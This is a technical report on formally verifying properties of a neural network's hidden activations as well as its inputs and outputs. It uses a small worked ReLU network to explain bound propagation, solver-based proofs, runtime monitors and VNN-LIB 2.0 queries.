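# Verifying the intermediate activations of a neural network as well as its inputs and outputs

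## What neural network verification proves, and what an internal property is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. An early example is Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. As Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Turing broke the routine into single instructions, proved a lemma about each one, and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole routine.

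A neural network is also a program, but training sets its numbers from examples and no person writes its rules. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does that whole job correctly. Researchers instead try to prove narrower claims, nearly always about the network's inputs and outputs. But the network also computes thousands or millions of numbers in between, and a verifier (a program that tries to prove a property for all inputs in a set, or to find an exception) can check properties of those too, such as whether a neuron ever exceeds 10 or always stays at zero. The results can strengthen a guarantee, but sometimes they only narrow it.

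### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network computes in layers. The input layer holds the input numbers, the output layer holds the result, and the hidden layers lie between them. Each hidden neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the products (usually with a constant), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The number this function returns is the neuron's activation. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" if it is zero.

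Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their definitions on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

- First hidden layer: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- Second hidden layer: n1 = ReLU(0.5·h1 − 0.2·h2) and n2 = ReLU(−0.5·h1 + 0.1·h2)
- Outputs: y1 = n1 − n2 and y2 = n2 − n1

The network predicts the class with the larger output. For the inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the first hidden layer gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, and the next layer gives n1 = 1 and n2 = 0. The outputs are then y1 = 1 and y2 = −1, so the network predicts class 1.

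Once you know which neurons in a ReLU network are on and which are off, the output is a linear function of the input. For the input just worked through, h1 and n1 are on and the other two are off, and for every input that shares this pattern the margin y1 − y2 is x1 − x2. If h2 is also on, the margin is 0.6·x1 − 1.4·x2. The network therefore has one linear formula for each on/off combination that some input can produce. The maximum number of combinations grows from 16 with four neurons to 2^300 with three hundred, and most of the difficulty of verification comes from that growth.

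### Properties of inputs and outputs

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) states the usual verification problem in terms of a network N, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs. This input-output property holds if, for every input x that satisfies P, the output N(x) satisfies Q. An input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

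Local robustness is by far the most studied property. A network is locally robust at a reference input, such as a photograph it labels correctly, if it assigns the same label to every input within a small distance ε. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so "within ε" means that no pixel's value changes by more than ε. In the small network, the inputs within 0.5 of the point (1.5, −1.5) on this measure form a square where x1 is between 1 and 2 and x2 is between −2 and −1. Local robustness at that point means that y1 exceeds y2 everywhere in the square.

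Other input-output properties are about safety or common sense. Albarghouthi's examples include a robot controller that must not choose "right" when there is an obstacle to the right, and a house-price model whose estimate should not fall as the floor area grows. Some properties refine robustness. Afzal and colleagues show a picture that a network labels "horse" with about 86% confidence, and a slightly altered copy that it labels "deer" with 24% confidence. This violates ordinary robustness. They define a relaxed version that allows misclassifications below a chosen confidence, and the network satisfies it for that picture when the threshold is 80%.

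None of these properties refers to a hidden neuron, by design. In Albarghouthi's small specification language, a precondition constrains the inputs and a postcondition constrains the results of running the network. He writes that properties govern input-output behaviour "but not the internals of the network". This suits the robot's owner, who cares where the robot goes. It also allows comparisons between networks that share no structure. For example, one of the textbook's sample properties requires a small, fast network to agree with the large one it replaces, and referring to hidden neurons would not help state that requirement.

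A limitation of input-output properties is that they cannot distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network into another that computes the same function but has more neurons that are on for some inputs in the set and off for others. Both networks satisfy the same input-output properties, but the proof is harder for the rewritten one because verifiers have to analyze the network's internal computations.

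### Solving constraints

One family of verifiers translates the question into a system of constraints. Each neuron gets one variable for its incoming sum and one for its output. A ReLU adds two conditional statements: if the incoming sum is above zero, the output equals the sum; if not, the output is zero. The verifier then adds the condition on the network's inputs and the opposite of the desired conclusion. For the small network, the conclusion y1 > y2 becomes y1 ≤ y2. If a solver finds values that satisfy every constraint, the values of x1 and x2 are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the property is true.

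The square around (1.5, −1.5) can be verified this way by hand. Inside it, x1 − x2 is at least 2, so h1 is always on, but h2 may be on or off. If h2 is off, then n1 = 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is at least 1. If h2 is on, then n1 = 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2, which is also at least 1. In both cases n2 = 0, so y1 is larger than y2 everywhere in the square.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) does this sort of case analysis systematically, combining logical search with arithmetic. Mixed-integer programming reaches the same answers by representing each on/off choice as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Albarghouthi points out that the SMT and mixed-integer problems are equivalent for linear constraints like these, and that both are NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

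### Propagating bounds

The other family does not start by separating cases. It pushes the whole set of inputs through the network at once and keeps, for each neuron, a range that certainly contains every activation that can occur. In the simplest version the range is an interval. For the same square:

| Quantity | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | always on |
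| h2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | on or off |
| n1 | 0.8 to 2 | 0.8 to 2 | always on |
| n2 | −2 to −0.9 | 0 | always off |

The lower bound on n1 comes from the smallest h1 and the largest h2, which gives 0.5·2 − 0.2·1 = 0.8. The upper bound comes from the largest h1 and the smallest h2. Since n2 is zero, the margin y1 − y2 equals 2·n1, so it is at least 1.6. This is above zero, so the network predicts class 1 on the whole square. The calculation needs no case analysis, and the work grows only with the size of the network.

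The true minimum of the margin is 2, at the corner (1, −1). Intervals give 1.6 because they leave out how neurons depend on each other. The calculation combined h1 = 2 with h2 = 1, but no input produces both values. h1 equals 2 only at (1, −1), where h2 is 0, and h2 reaches 1 only at (2, −1), where h1 is 3. The set of values that the intervals allow is called an over-approximation because it contains every value that can occur and some that cannot.

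This doesn't matter for proving which class wins, but intervals over the whole square can't prove that the margin is always at least 1.8, although it is. Cutting the square in half at x1 = 1.5 and repeating the arithmetic does prove it, because the bound for the worse half is 1.8. Another way is to split on h2 rather than on the input, and keep each neuron as a linear formula in x1 and x2 instead of an interval. Both cases then give a bound of exactly 2. The constraint solver considered the same two cases, so the families of methods are more similar than they look.

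In practice, tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into parts and bounds each one (branch and bound). For smaller networks, it passes tight bounds to a mixed-integer solver. Ladner and colleagues ran a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that searches for counterexamples and otherwise relies on bound propagation without splitting. On the Relusplitter benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 96 properties and SuperSimple proved 28, which gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps.

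### What "proved" means

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it accepts. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Its ranges include every value that can occur, so its proofs are valid, but a failed proof does not show whether the property is true. In a description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the French tool PyRAT claim that it is sound, because its output bounds always over-approximate the true results, and that it is complete for ReLU networks.

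A verifier can take a long time to answer a question. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers whose training was intended to make them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these networks unanswered. For the network with the highest share of unanswered questions, the figure was about one in seven.

Soundness is a property of an algorithm, and the program that implements it may have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave most of these answers, and α,β-CROWN gave only one. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Many verification algorithms also assume exact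 real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they are valid, but concede that the rule does not completely remove the problem.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed in 2026 about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers are much harder to verify. On two transformer image classifiers with around 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

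### Properties of what happens inside

While computing the margin of 1.6, the interval calculation also proved that h1 never exceeds 4 on the square, that n1 never drops below 0.8 and that n2 never turns on. Each of these facts about a hidden neuron holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square, and each serves the same purpose as a lemma about a single instruction in Turing's proof. An internal property is a claim like these, about the activations of one or more hidden neurons.

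Verifiers that propagate bounds therefore routinely prove internal properties, at least one for every neuron, but report only the result for the output. They also tighten these internal bounds, because a loose bound early in the network loosens every bound after it. α,β-CROWN, for example, adjusts the bounds on the intermediate layers together with those on the final layer. In a constraint solver, hidden neurons are variables like any other, so constraining h2 takes one more inequality. One query language now lets users name hidden neurons directly.

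Some of the bounds a modern tool has in memory when it finishes may hold for only part of the input set, so it would be a mistake to publish them all as facts about the network. For example, a bound that the tool computed after assuming h2 is off holds only for inputs that turn h2 off. A procedure added to α,β-CROWN in 2025 also discards parts of the input set once it has ruled out counterexamples there, then tightens the intermediate bounds on what is left. Those tighter bounds are valid for the proof, but they don't describe the neuron's behaviour on the original set. Anyone who wants bounds for the original set has to request them separately.

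An internal property may limit a value, as "h1 is at most 4" does, or it may only specify which neurons are on and which are off. Gopinath and colleagues call the second kind a decision pattern, and other papers call it a neural activation pattern. This report uses "activation pattern" for both. An activation pattern consists of a list of neurons that must be on and a list of neurons that must be off, and any other neurons are free. An input satisfies the pattern if every neuron on the first list has an activation above zero and every neuron on the second has an activation of exactly zero.

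So far the internal property has been the conclusion, as in "for every input in the square, n2 is off." Gopinath and colleagues make it the premise. They look for patterns that guarantee an acceptable output for every input that satisfies them, not only for inputs in a square or near a reference image. One such pattern is "n1 on, n2 off". If n1 is above zero and n2 is zero, then y1 = n1 is positive and y2 = −n1 is negative, so the network predicts class 1 whatever the input was. A pattern like this one, whose neurons all belong to a single hidden layer, is called a layer property.

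They look inside the network partly because networks don't come with a requirements document. A network learns from examples, and hardly anyone could say beforehand what n1 should do. So they extract candidate patterns from the trained network and use a verifier to check whether each one implies the output property.

The pattern "h1 on, h2 off" in the first hidden layer is also a layer property for class 1. An input satisfies it when x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Only half of the square around (1.5, −1.5) meets the second condition. At (1.5, −1.2), in the other half, h2 is 0.3, so the pattern fails, but the network still predicts class 1 by a margin of 2.58. The pattern on n1 and n2 holds at every point of the square.

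## When an internal property strengthens a guarantee and when it weakens it

Whether an internal property strengthens or weakens a guarantee depends on whether it is a conclusion, an intermediate step or an assumption in the proof. In the small network, a proof about the square around (1.5, −1.5) that assumes "h1 on, h2 off" covers only half of the square, even though the network is also correct on the other half. A proof that uses "n1 on, n2 off" as an intermediate step covers the whole square.

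Let A be a set of inputs, S an internal property and B an output property. Researchers combine the three in four ways:

| Name | What the verifier proves | Inputs with a guaranteed output |
|---|---|---|
| Added conclusion | A implies B, and A implies S | All of A |
| Two-step proof | A implies S, and S implies B | All of A (and, as a by-product, any other input that satisfies S) |
| Monitored premise | S implies B for every input, and a separate check tests S in use | Every input that passes the check, inside A or not |
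| Joint premise | A and S together imply B | Only those inputs in A that satisfy S |

### Added conclusion

Let A be the square around (1.5, −1.5) and let B be "y1 exceeds y2", which the hand calculations have already established on A. Suppose a verifier also proves that every activation on A is at most 10, which is true because the largest is h1 = 4. The combined claim is stronger than "A implies B" in the sense that fewer networks satisfy it, and the bound is useful to an engineer who cares about the size of the activations. But it rules out no further bad outputs on A, because the proof of B already showed that there are none.

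### Two-step proof

Now let S be "n1 on, n2 off". The interval calculation showed that A implies S, and S implies B for any input. Together these steps prove that A implies B, the same result as a direct proof.

Gopinath and colleagues state this as a rule for breaking up hard proofs. They call S an interpolant, a term from ordinary program verification for an intermediate statement that is weak enough to follow from the premise A and strong enough to imply the conclusion B. "h1 on, h2 off" is too strong to follow from A for the square, so a two-step proof through it fails whether or not B holds.

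Using S reduces the work of verification because the proof that A implies S involves only the layers up to S, and the proof that S implies B involves only the layers after it. The proof that S implies B can also be reused for any other input set that leads to S. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a related saving on part of the vision network of a one-tenth-scale self-driving car. The verifier set bounds on the hidden layers and checked four re-tuned versions of the network against them instead of starting again. Each check took less than ten percent of the effort of the original verification.

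### Monitored premise

The result that S implies B does not depend on A. At the input (10, −3), far outside the square, n1 is 5.1 and n2 is 0, so the pattern holds and the network must predict class 1. At (4, 3), n1 is 0 and n2 is 0.2, so the pattern fails and the theorem does not apply (the network predicts class 2). Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore needs a runtime monitor, which checks S for each input while the network is in use. Verification researchers call the combination an assume-guarantee proof, because the guarantee holds only when the assumption, S, does.

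This form can apply to inputs that nobody listed in advance, but a proof of "S implies B" can also hold only because no input satisfies S. For example, in the pattern "n1 on, n2 on", n1 is on only if 0.5·h1 exceeds 0.2·h2, and n2 is on only if 0.5·h1 is below 0.1·h2. Since h2 is never negative, no input meets both conditions. A verifier will correctly prove that this pattern implies class 1 and also that it implies class 2. The theorem needs to come with its coverage, the share of real inputs that satisfy S, which is zero here.

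S can also be so close to the output that testing it adds nothing. In the small network, "n1 on, n2 off" holds for exactly the inputs that the network puts in class 1, so a monitor could read the predicted class instead. Gopinath and colleagues warn against choosing a layer too near the output for much the same reason. If B is simple enough to test on each output as it appears, testing S needs some other advantage. The test may come early enough to save computation, or S may also indicate that the input is of a familiar kind.

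### Joint premise

The claim with the joint premise is the easiest of these to misread. The small network is robust at (1.5, −1.5) for every ε below 1.5. At ε = 2 robustness fails, because the input (0, 0.5) gives y1 = −0.05 and y2 = 0.05, which is class 2. If the premise also requires "h1 on, h2 off", the claim is true at ε = 2, because every input within 2 of the reference point that satisfies this pattern gets class 1. It is also true at ε = 2,000. The network has not become more robust. The added condition excludes (0, 0.5), because h1 is off there.

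The joint claim follows from "A implies B" for any S, but the reverse does not hold, because the joint claim doesn't cover inputs that break S. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) apply this form to image classifiers and write that it targets valid test inputs instead of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. An attacker who finds an input that breaks S has not contradicted the theorem, so it makes little sense to compare a radius that depends on S with one that doesn't. A runtime monitor for S helps by giving a warning when an input breaks S and so falls outside the theorem.

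### Why inputs and outputs cannot settle S

It might seem that enough checks on inputs and outputs would eventually reveal whether an internal property holds. They can't, and two extra neurons are enough to prove it. Add these to the second hidden layer of the small network:

- n3 = ReLU(50·h1), with weight +1 into y1
- n4 = ReLU(25·h1), with weight −2 into y1

Neither n3 nor n4 feeds into y2. Since h1 is never negative, n3 is 50·h1 and n4 is 25·h1, so together they contribute 50·h1 − 2·25·h1 = 0 to y1. The outputs are therefore the same as before for every input, including those outside the square.

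In the original network, every activation on the square is at most 4, so the property "every activation is at most 10" is true. In the altered network, h1 still runs from 2 to 4, so n3 runs from 100 to 200 and n4 from 50 to 100, and the property is false at every point of the square. Any procedure that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same answer for both networks, however many inputs it tests, so its answer is wrong for one of them.

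The extra pair also makes B harder to prove, although B is still true. Interval propagation does not track that n3 is always twice n4. It combines the lowest n3 with the highest n4, so its lower bound on the margin y1 − y2 falls from 1.6 to −98.4. A verifier that relied on intervals alone could no longer show that the network predicts class 1.

### The objection that only behaviour matters

An engineer might reply that none of this is a reason to care about n3, because a network affects the world through its outputs. If a verifier has proved B for every relevant input, then no relevant input gives a bad output, and a hidden value of 200 does no harm. A rule against large activations would reject the altered network and accept the original, although they behave identically. It would also make the specification depend on internal details that can change whenever someone reorganises the model.

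In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) adopt much the same view as a design principle for the standard language for writing verifier queries. They argue that a query should constrain the mathematical function a network represents, not the internal details of a particular file format. Yet their language also includes a command for constraining hidden values, which they justify with cases such as reasoning about attention mechanisms or about the encodings inside an encoder-decoder network.

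The objection is right when someone can write down the relevant inputs, the proof is about the computation the hardware actually performs, and the outputs are the network's only effect. Each of these conditions can fail.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied requirements for a network that Audi had developed, such as never suggesting that a car steer strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. They found it practically impossible to express "the road bends strongly to the right" as constraints on pixels. If A contains every possible image, the verifier always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them as unrealistic because they lack textures and the like. Small neighbourhoods around known images leave out too many relevant inputs. Geng and colleagues show that a new handwritten digit can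 lie much farther from the nearest training image than an adversarial example does, so no neighbourhood that a verifier could prove safe would reach it. Albarghouthi reports that a number of verification researchers, himself included, think specification is harder than verification. If nobody can write down A, a verifier can't prove B for all relevant inputs, but an internal property with a monitor can take the place of the missing description.

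The objection also depends on the hardware computing the function in the proof. But the hardware rounds, because floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that a verifier which ignores this rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights. When two large numbers cancel, a small number that mattered can be lost. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity give an example in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), where 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision.

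Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, produced this effect in a network much like the one with n3 and n4. Murray took a classifier of handwritten digits, added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and subtracted the resulting contribution at the output. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, and a formally verified certifier that reasons in real arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust. But neighbouring single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, and the gap between the computed and exact outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently when it ran in single precision. A similar change to a classifier of small colour photographs led to 370 false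 certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

Murray designed these networks to fail. On the unaltered models, the same search found no false certificates at the usual distances, so the danger comes mainly from tampered weights or from hidden values whose size nobody has checked. A proved bound on activations checks that size, which matters because rounding errors grow with it and some hardware clips values that are too large to store. A defender of the objection can still answer that the proper remedy is to prove B for the floating-point program itself, and Murray presents a certifier that does this for simple networks. In that case, bounds on hidden values are again steps in a proof about behaviour. Szász and colleagues argue that such proofs are significantly harder to compute, and they misled every verifier they tested with networks whose behaviour depended on the computing environment.

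Finally, a component other than the output layer may use the hidden values. Gopinath and colleagues built a digit classifier that checks whether the activations at a chosen layer match a pattern for some digit and, if they do, returns that digit without running the remaining layers. This cut running time by 22%, but accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03% because they had tested the patterns on held-out images instead of proving them. A runtime monitor may also use hidden values. If it raised an alarm at any activation above 10, it would raise none anywhere on the square for the original network, but would raise one at every point for the altered network. You could call these hidden values outputs of a larger system and still say that only behaviour matters, but the specification would still have to include them.

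### Extra assumptions

Every proof about a network rests on assumptions, such as that the verifier has no bugs. An internal property can add five more, depending on the form of the claim.

Verifying an internal property requires access to the weights. A proof about inputs and outputs usually does too, but an outsider who can only query the network can still search for a counterexample to an input-output property. As the example of the cancelling neurons shows, the same outsider cannot test a bound on activations. Anyone who monitors S while the network is in use must also be able to read the hidden layer on every run.

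The file that the verifier analyses must match the one that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two can come to differ. Developers train a model as a program, then export it to another format for the verifier, and the export may record only the operations that one run executed. A conversion that preserves the function exactly also preserves its input-output properties, but it can change whether an internal property holds. For example, if an optimiser deleted n3 and n4 because they cancel, every output would stay the same, but "every activation is at most 10" would change from false to true.

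The identity of each neuron must also stay fixed. Suppose someone swaps the two neurons in the first hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Every output stays the same, but the pattern "first neuron on, second neuron off" changes meaning. Before the swap, it meant x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and it guaranteed class 1. After the swap, it means x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, where n1 is off and n2 is on, so it guarantees class 2. A monitor that still used the old positions would attach the wrong guarantee to every input that matched the pattern. Identifying neurons by name doesn't fully solve this because, as Roy and colleagues note, corresponding neurons in two equivalent models may have different names, and exporting a model again can change them.

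If a proof assumes S, then S has to hold when the network is in use. Cheng and colleagues record the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a late layer takes on the training data, then prove the output property for all values within those ranges. They accept the proof on condition that a monitor warns when a value falls outside its range. If a neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, an activation of 0.7 sets off the warning. The output may still be fine, but the proof no longer covers it, so the surrounding system needs another safe course of action. Cheng and colleagues would want such a monitor even without a proof, because an unusual value can indicate gaps in the training data or conditions that the designers did not plan for.

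The last assumption is that S means what people take it to mean. In the small network, "h1 on" means that x1 is greater than x2. The meaning of neurons deep inside a driving network is less obvious, so Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier that reads the late hidden neurons and outputs whether the road bends to the right. Their proof covers the images for which the classifier outputs "true", so it is a proof about bends only if they assume that the classifier is right about every possible image, which they call perfect generalization. If this assumption fails, some images that do show a bend fall outside the proof. If γ is the probability of drawing such an image, the proof gives only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the driving network also behaves safely on the images they used to train the classifier.

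## How a property of hidden neurons is written and checked

A verifier can prove a claim about n1 only if the claim is written in a language the verifier can read. This is usually VNN-LIB, the language of the annual competition. A VNN-LIB file contains only the claim. The network is in a separate file, normally in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, which stores it as a graph of operations such as "multiply by this matrix" or "apply ReLU".

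Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not refer to hidden neurons. It only had variables for the elements of a single input, which began with X, and a single output, which began with Y. People who needed to refer to anything else changed the network. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, whose designers wanted to compare the output with a linear function of the input. The designers added a connection that carries the inputs unchanged to the output layer, so that the specification could refer to both there. The same method works for hidden neurons, because you can copy n1 to an extra output and constrain the copy. However, the verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs. Roy and colleagues make the same complaint about the similar practice of merging several networks into one before verification.

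In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) announced a version that makes this editing unnecessary. Its new command, declare-hidden, ties a variable in the query to a named tensor (an array of numbers) that the network computes between its input and output. Roy and colleagues suggest using it for encodings and for attention, but they verify neither. In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, called an encoding, and the decoder builds the output from it. A user might want to know whether the encoding stays in a region where the decoder works reliably. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to weight each part of its input.

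### Satisfiability

A VNN-LIB query declares one or more networks and then lists assertions. The verifier has to decide whether any input makes all the assertions true. If one does, the query is satisfiable and the verifier returns that input; otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable.

As with any constraint solver, you prove a property by asserting its opposite, so the competition counts "unsatisfiable" as a proof.

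In the formal definition by Roy and colleagues, a satisfying assignment specifies only the input values, and the network computes every hidden and output value from them. So the assertion "n1 is at least 0.8" restricts the inputs to those that produce such a value, but doesn't set n1 directly. To find out what the network would do if n1 were forced to 5, one has to cut the network after n1's layer and treat that layer's values as a new input.

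### Two queries that look alike

The query below is used to prove that n1 is at least 0.8 everywhere in the square around (1.5, −1.5). Real query files also begin with a line giving the version of the standard.

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-hidden N real [2] "relu2_out")
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 1.0) (<= X[0] 2.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -2.0) (<= X[1] -1.0)))
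(assert (< N[0] 0.8))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1 and N[0] is n1. The operator comes first, so the last line means n1 < 0.8. The text in quotation marks is the tensor's name in the ONNX file, and the type "real" lets the verifier use exact arithmetic instead of the hardware's rounded arithmetic. The last assertion negates the desired bound. No input in the square satisfies it, so the query is unsatisfiable and the bound is proved.

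For the second query, keep everything except the last line, and put these two lines in its place:

```
(assert (>= N[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

This query is also unsatisfiable, but that shows only that no input in the square has both n1 ≥ 0.8 and y1 ≤ y2. The bound on n1 is now an assumption, so the query would still be unsatisfiable if half the inputs in the square violated it.

In VNN-LIB, "assert" means "consider only inputs for which this is true", so a bound you want to prove is written negated, and a bound you only assume is written as it is. The two queries are easy to confuse because "assert" in most programming languages means "check that this is true". A programmer who reads the second query that way will think the verifier has checked the bound on n1, when it has only assumed it.

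Widening the square to ε = 2 separates the queries. The network is not robust there, since the input (0, 0.5) gets class 2.

| Assertions besides the square | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | What "unsatisfiable" proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 < 0.8 | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | n1 is at least 0.8 on the whole square |
| y1 ≤ y2 | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | the whole square gets class 1 |
| n1 ≥ 0.8 and y1 ≤ y2 | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | inputs in the square with n1 ≥ 0.8 get class 1 |

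At ε = 2, the query in the last row proves only a claim with a joint premise, and that premise excludes (0, 0.5) because n1 is 0 there. At ε = 0.5, the same query is a valid half of a proof because the first row supplies the bound it assumes.

An assumption can also exclude every input, as the impossible pattern "n1 on, n2 on" does. A simple way to check for this is to delete the output assertion and run the query again. If the query is still unsatisfiable, no input meets the assumption and the property holds only vacuously.

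A different mistake is possible when both the bound and the output property are meant as conclusions. It is tempting to negate each one and assert both negations. But the verifier then looks for an input that breaks both, and an input that breaks only one does not count. Take the false claim that n1 is at least 1.5 on the smaller square (at (1, −1) it is 1). If you assert n1 < 1.5 and also y1 ≤ y2, the query is unsatisfiable, because no input in the square satisfies the second condition. To check both conclusions in one query, you have to join the negations with "or":

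```
(assert (or (< N[0] 1.5) (<= Y[0] Y[1])))
```

The verifier can now return (1, −1). An activation pattern must also be negated, so "n1 on, n2 off" becomes "n1 is zero or n2 is above zero".

Negating a bound also tends to produce a strict inequality, which some verifiers reject. For example, the negation of n1 ≥ 0.8 is n1 < 0.8. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows both strict and non-strict inequalities. But Marabou, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN did not accept strict ones, according to an undated page of the manual for CAISAR, a platform that passes specifications to several verifiers. CAISAR therefore treated strict inequalities as non-strict, which its developers admitted is incorrect in general. Agate, a new and unfinished tool in the 2026 competition, had the same limitation.

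Replacing n1 < 1 with n1 ≤ 1 matters only at the boundary. The smallest value of n1 on the smaller square is exactly 1, so "n1 is at least 1" is true, but a verifier that makes this substitution will return (1, −1) as a false counterexample. The substitution can't produce a false proof, because the looser query allows every input that the strict one does. If the looser query has no solution, neither does the strict one.

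### Naming a hidden neuron

The name in quotation marks is the part of the query that is easy to get wrong. A typical ONNX file computes a hidden layer by multiplying by the weights, adding the constants, and applying ReLU, and each step has its own named output tensor. For the second hidden layer, the tensor before the ReLU holds the incoming sums, and on the smaller square the sum for n2 runs from −2 to −0.9. The tensor after the ReLU holds the activations, where n2 is 0. A claim that every value in the layer's tensor lies between 0 and 10 is therefore true after the ReLU but false before it at every point of the square.

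Names can also change when developers retrain a model or update their tools and export it again. VNN-LIB 2.0 queries are designed to withstand this. They don't mention the names that the file gives to inputs and outputs, because the verifier matches them by their order. They also leave the rest of the network's structure open, so the same query works on any model with inputs and outputs of the right shape. Roy and colleagues present this as a consequence of their principle that a query should constrain the function and not the details of the file. A query with declare-hidden loses this protection because it has to cite a name from inside the file.

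The standard requires the model to contain a tensor with that name, element type and shape, so the query is invalid if the name has disappeared from the new file. But the rules can't detect a name that has moved to another tensor of the same type and shape. This could happen in the small network, where both hidden layers have two neurons. If "relu2_out" referred to the first layer after an export, a query meant to test "n1 is at least 1.5" would test h1 instead. Since h1 is at least 2 on the smaller square, the verifier would report the claim as proved, even though it is false for n1.

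Comparing two versions of a network raises the same problem. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare two networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining, so that the verifier can share deductions between them. A user could ask whether the value of hidden neuron n1 ever differs by more than 0.1 between the versions. But the standard doesn't match up the hidden neurons of the two networks, so the user has to find the neuron's name in each file.

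Mathematically, declare-hidden doesn't contradict the principle. The standard treats a named tensor as one more function of the input, much as if the network had an extra output, and the query constrains that function. But the user loses the practical benefit of having queries that survive changes to the file. That loss seems acceptable when the question really is about one particular computation, but a proof of this kind should be stored with the exact model file it refers to. Roy and colleagues already recommend recording the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB used in any verification, which people sometimes leave out.

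### How a verifier uses constraints on hidden neurons

Verifiers already handle constraints on hidden neurons. When a ReLU neuron is fixed as on or off, only one of its two conditional statements applies, and linear constraints can replace that statement. Each neuron fixed in advance halves the maximum number of on/off combinations.

A neuron is *stable* on an input set if it is on for every input in the set or off for every one. Verifiers look for stable neurons because they can fix the state of each one without excluding any inputs. On the smaller square, the interval calculation showed that h1 and n1 are always on and n2 is always off. Only h2 is unstable, so a verifier has two cases to consider instead of 16.

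Stability depends on the input set. At ε = 2, the ranges of the incoming sums are:

- −1 to 7 for h1
- −4 to 4 for h2
- −0.8 to 3.5 for n1
- −3.5 to 0.4 for n2

All of these ranges include zero, so interval propagation can't fix any neuron. Adding the assertion n1 ≥ 0.8 fixes n1 as on, which makes 0.5·h1 − 0.2·h2 at least 0.8. Since h2 is never negative, h1 must be at least 1.6, so h1 is on too. The incoming sum of n2 is then at most −0.8, so n2 is off. The assertion has now fixed three of the four neurons, and y1 − y2 = 2·n1 ≥ 1.6 follows without considering the two cases for h2.

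The proof became easy because the assertion excluded the difficult inputs, including every counterexample. Fixing a neuron by assertion shrinks the search by covering fewer inputs, whereas a neuron that is already stable across the input set shrinks it without weakening the guarantee.

When only unstable neurons remain, the verifier splits on them and has to check both the on and off cases. Ladner and colleagues reproduce descriptions of several tools that do this. PyRAT splits on ReLU neurons in larger networks and on the inputs in smaller ones, while CORA splits on both at once. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of on/off choices is impossible, it records a rule that excludes the combination so that it doesn't search it again. For the small network, "n1 and n2 are never both on" would be such a rule, and it is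 itself an internal property.

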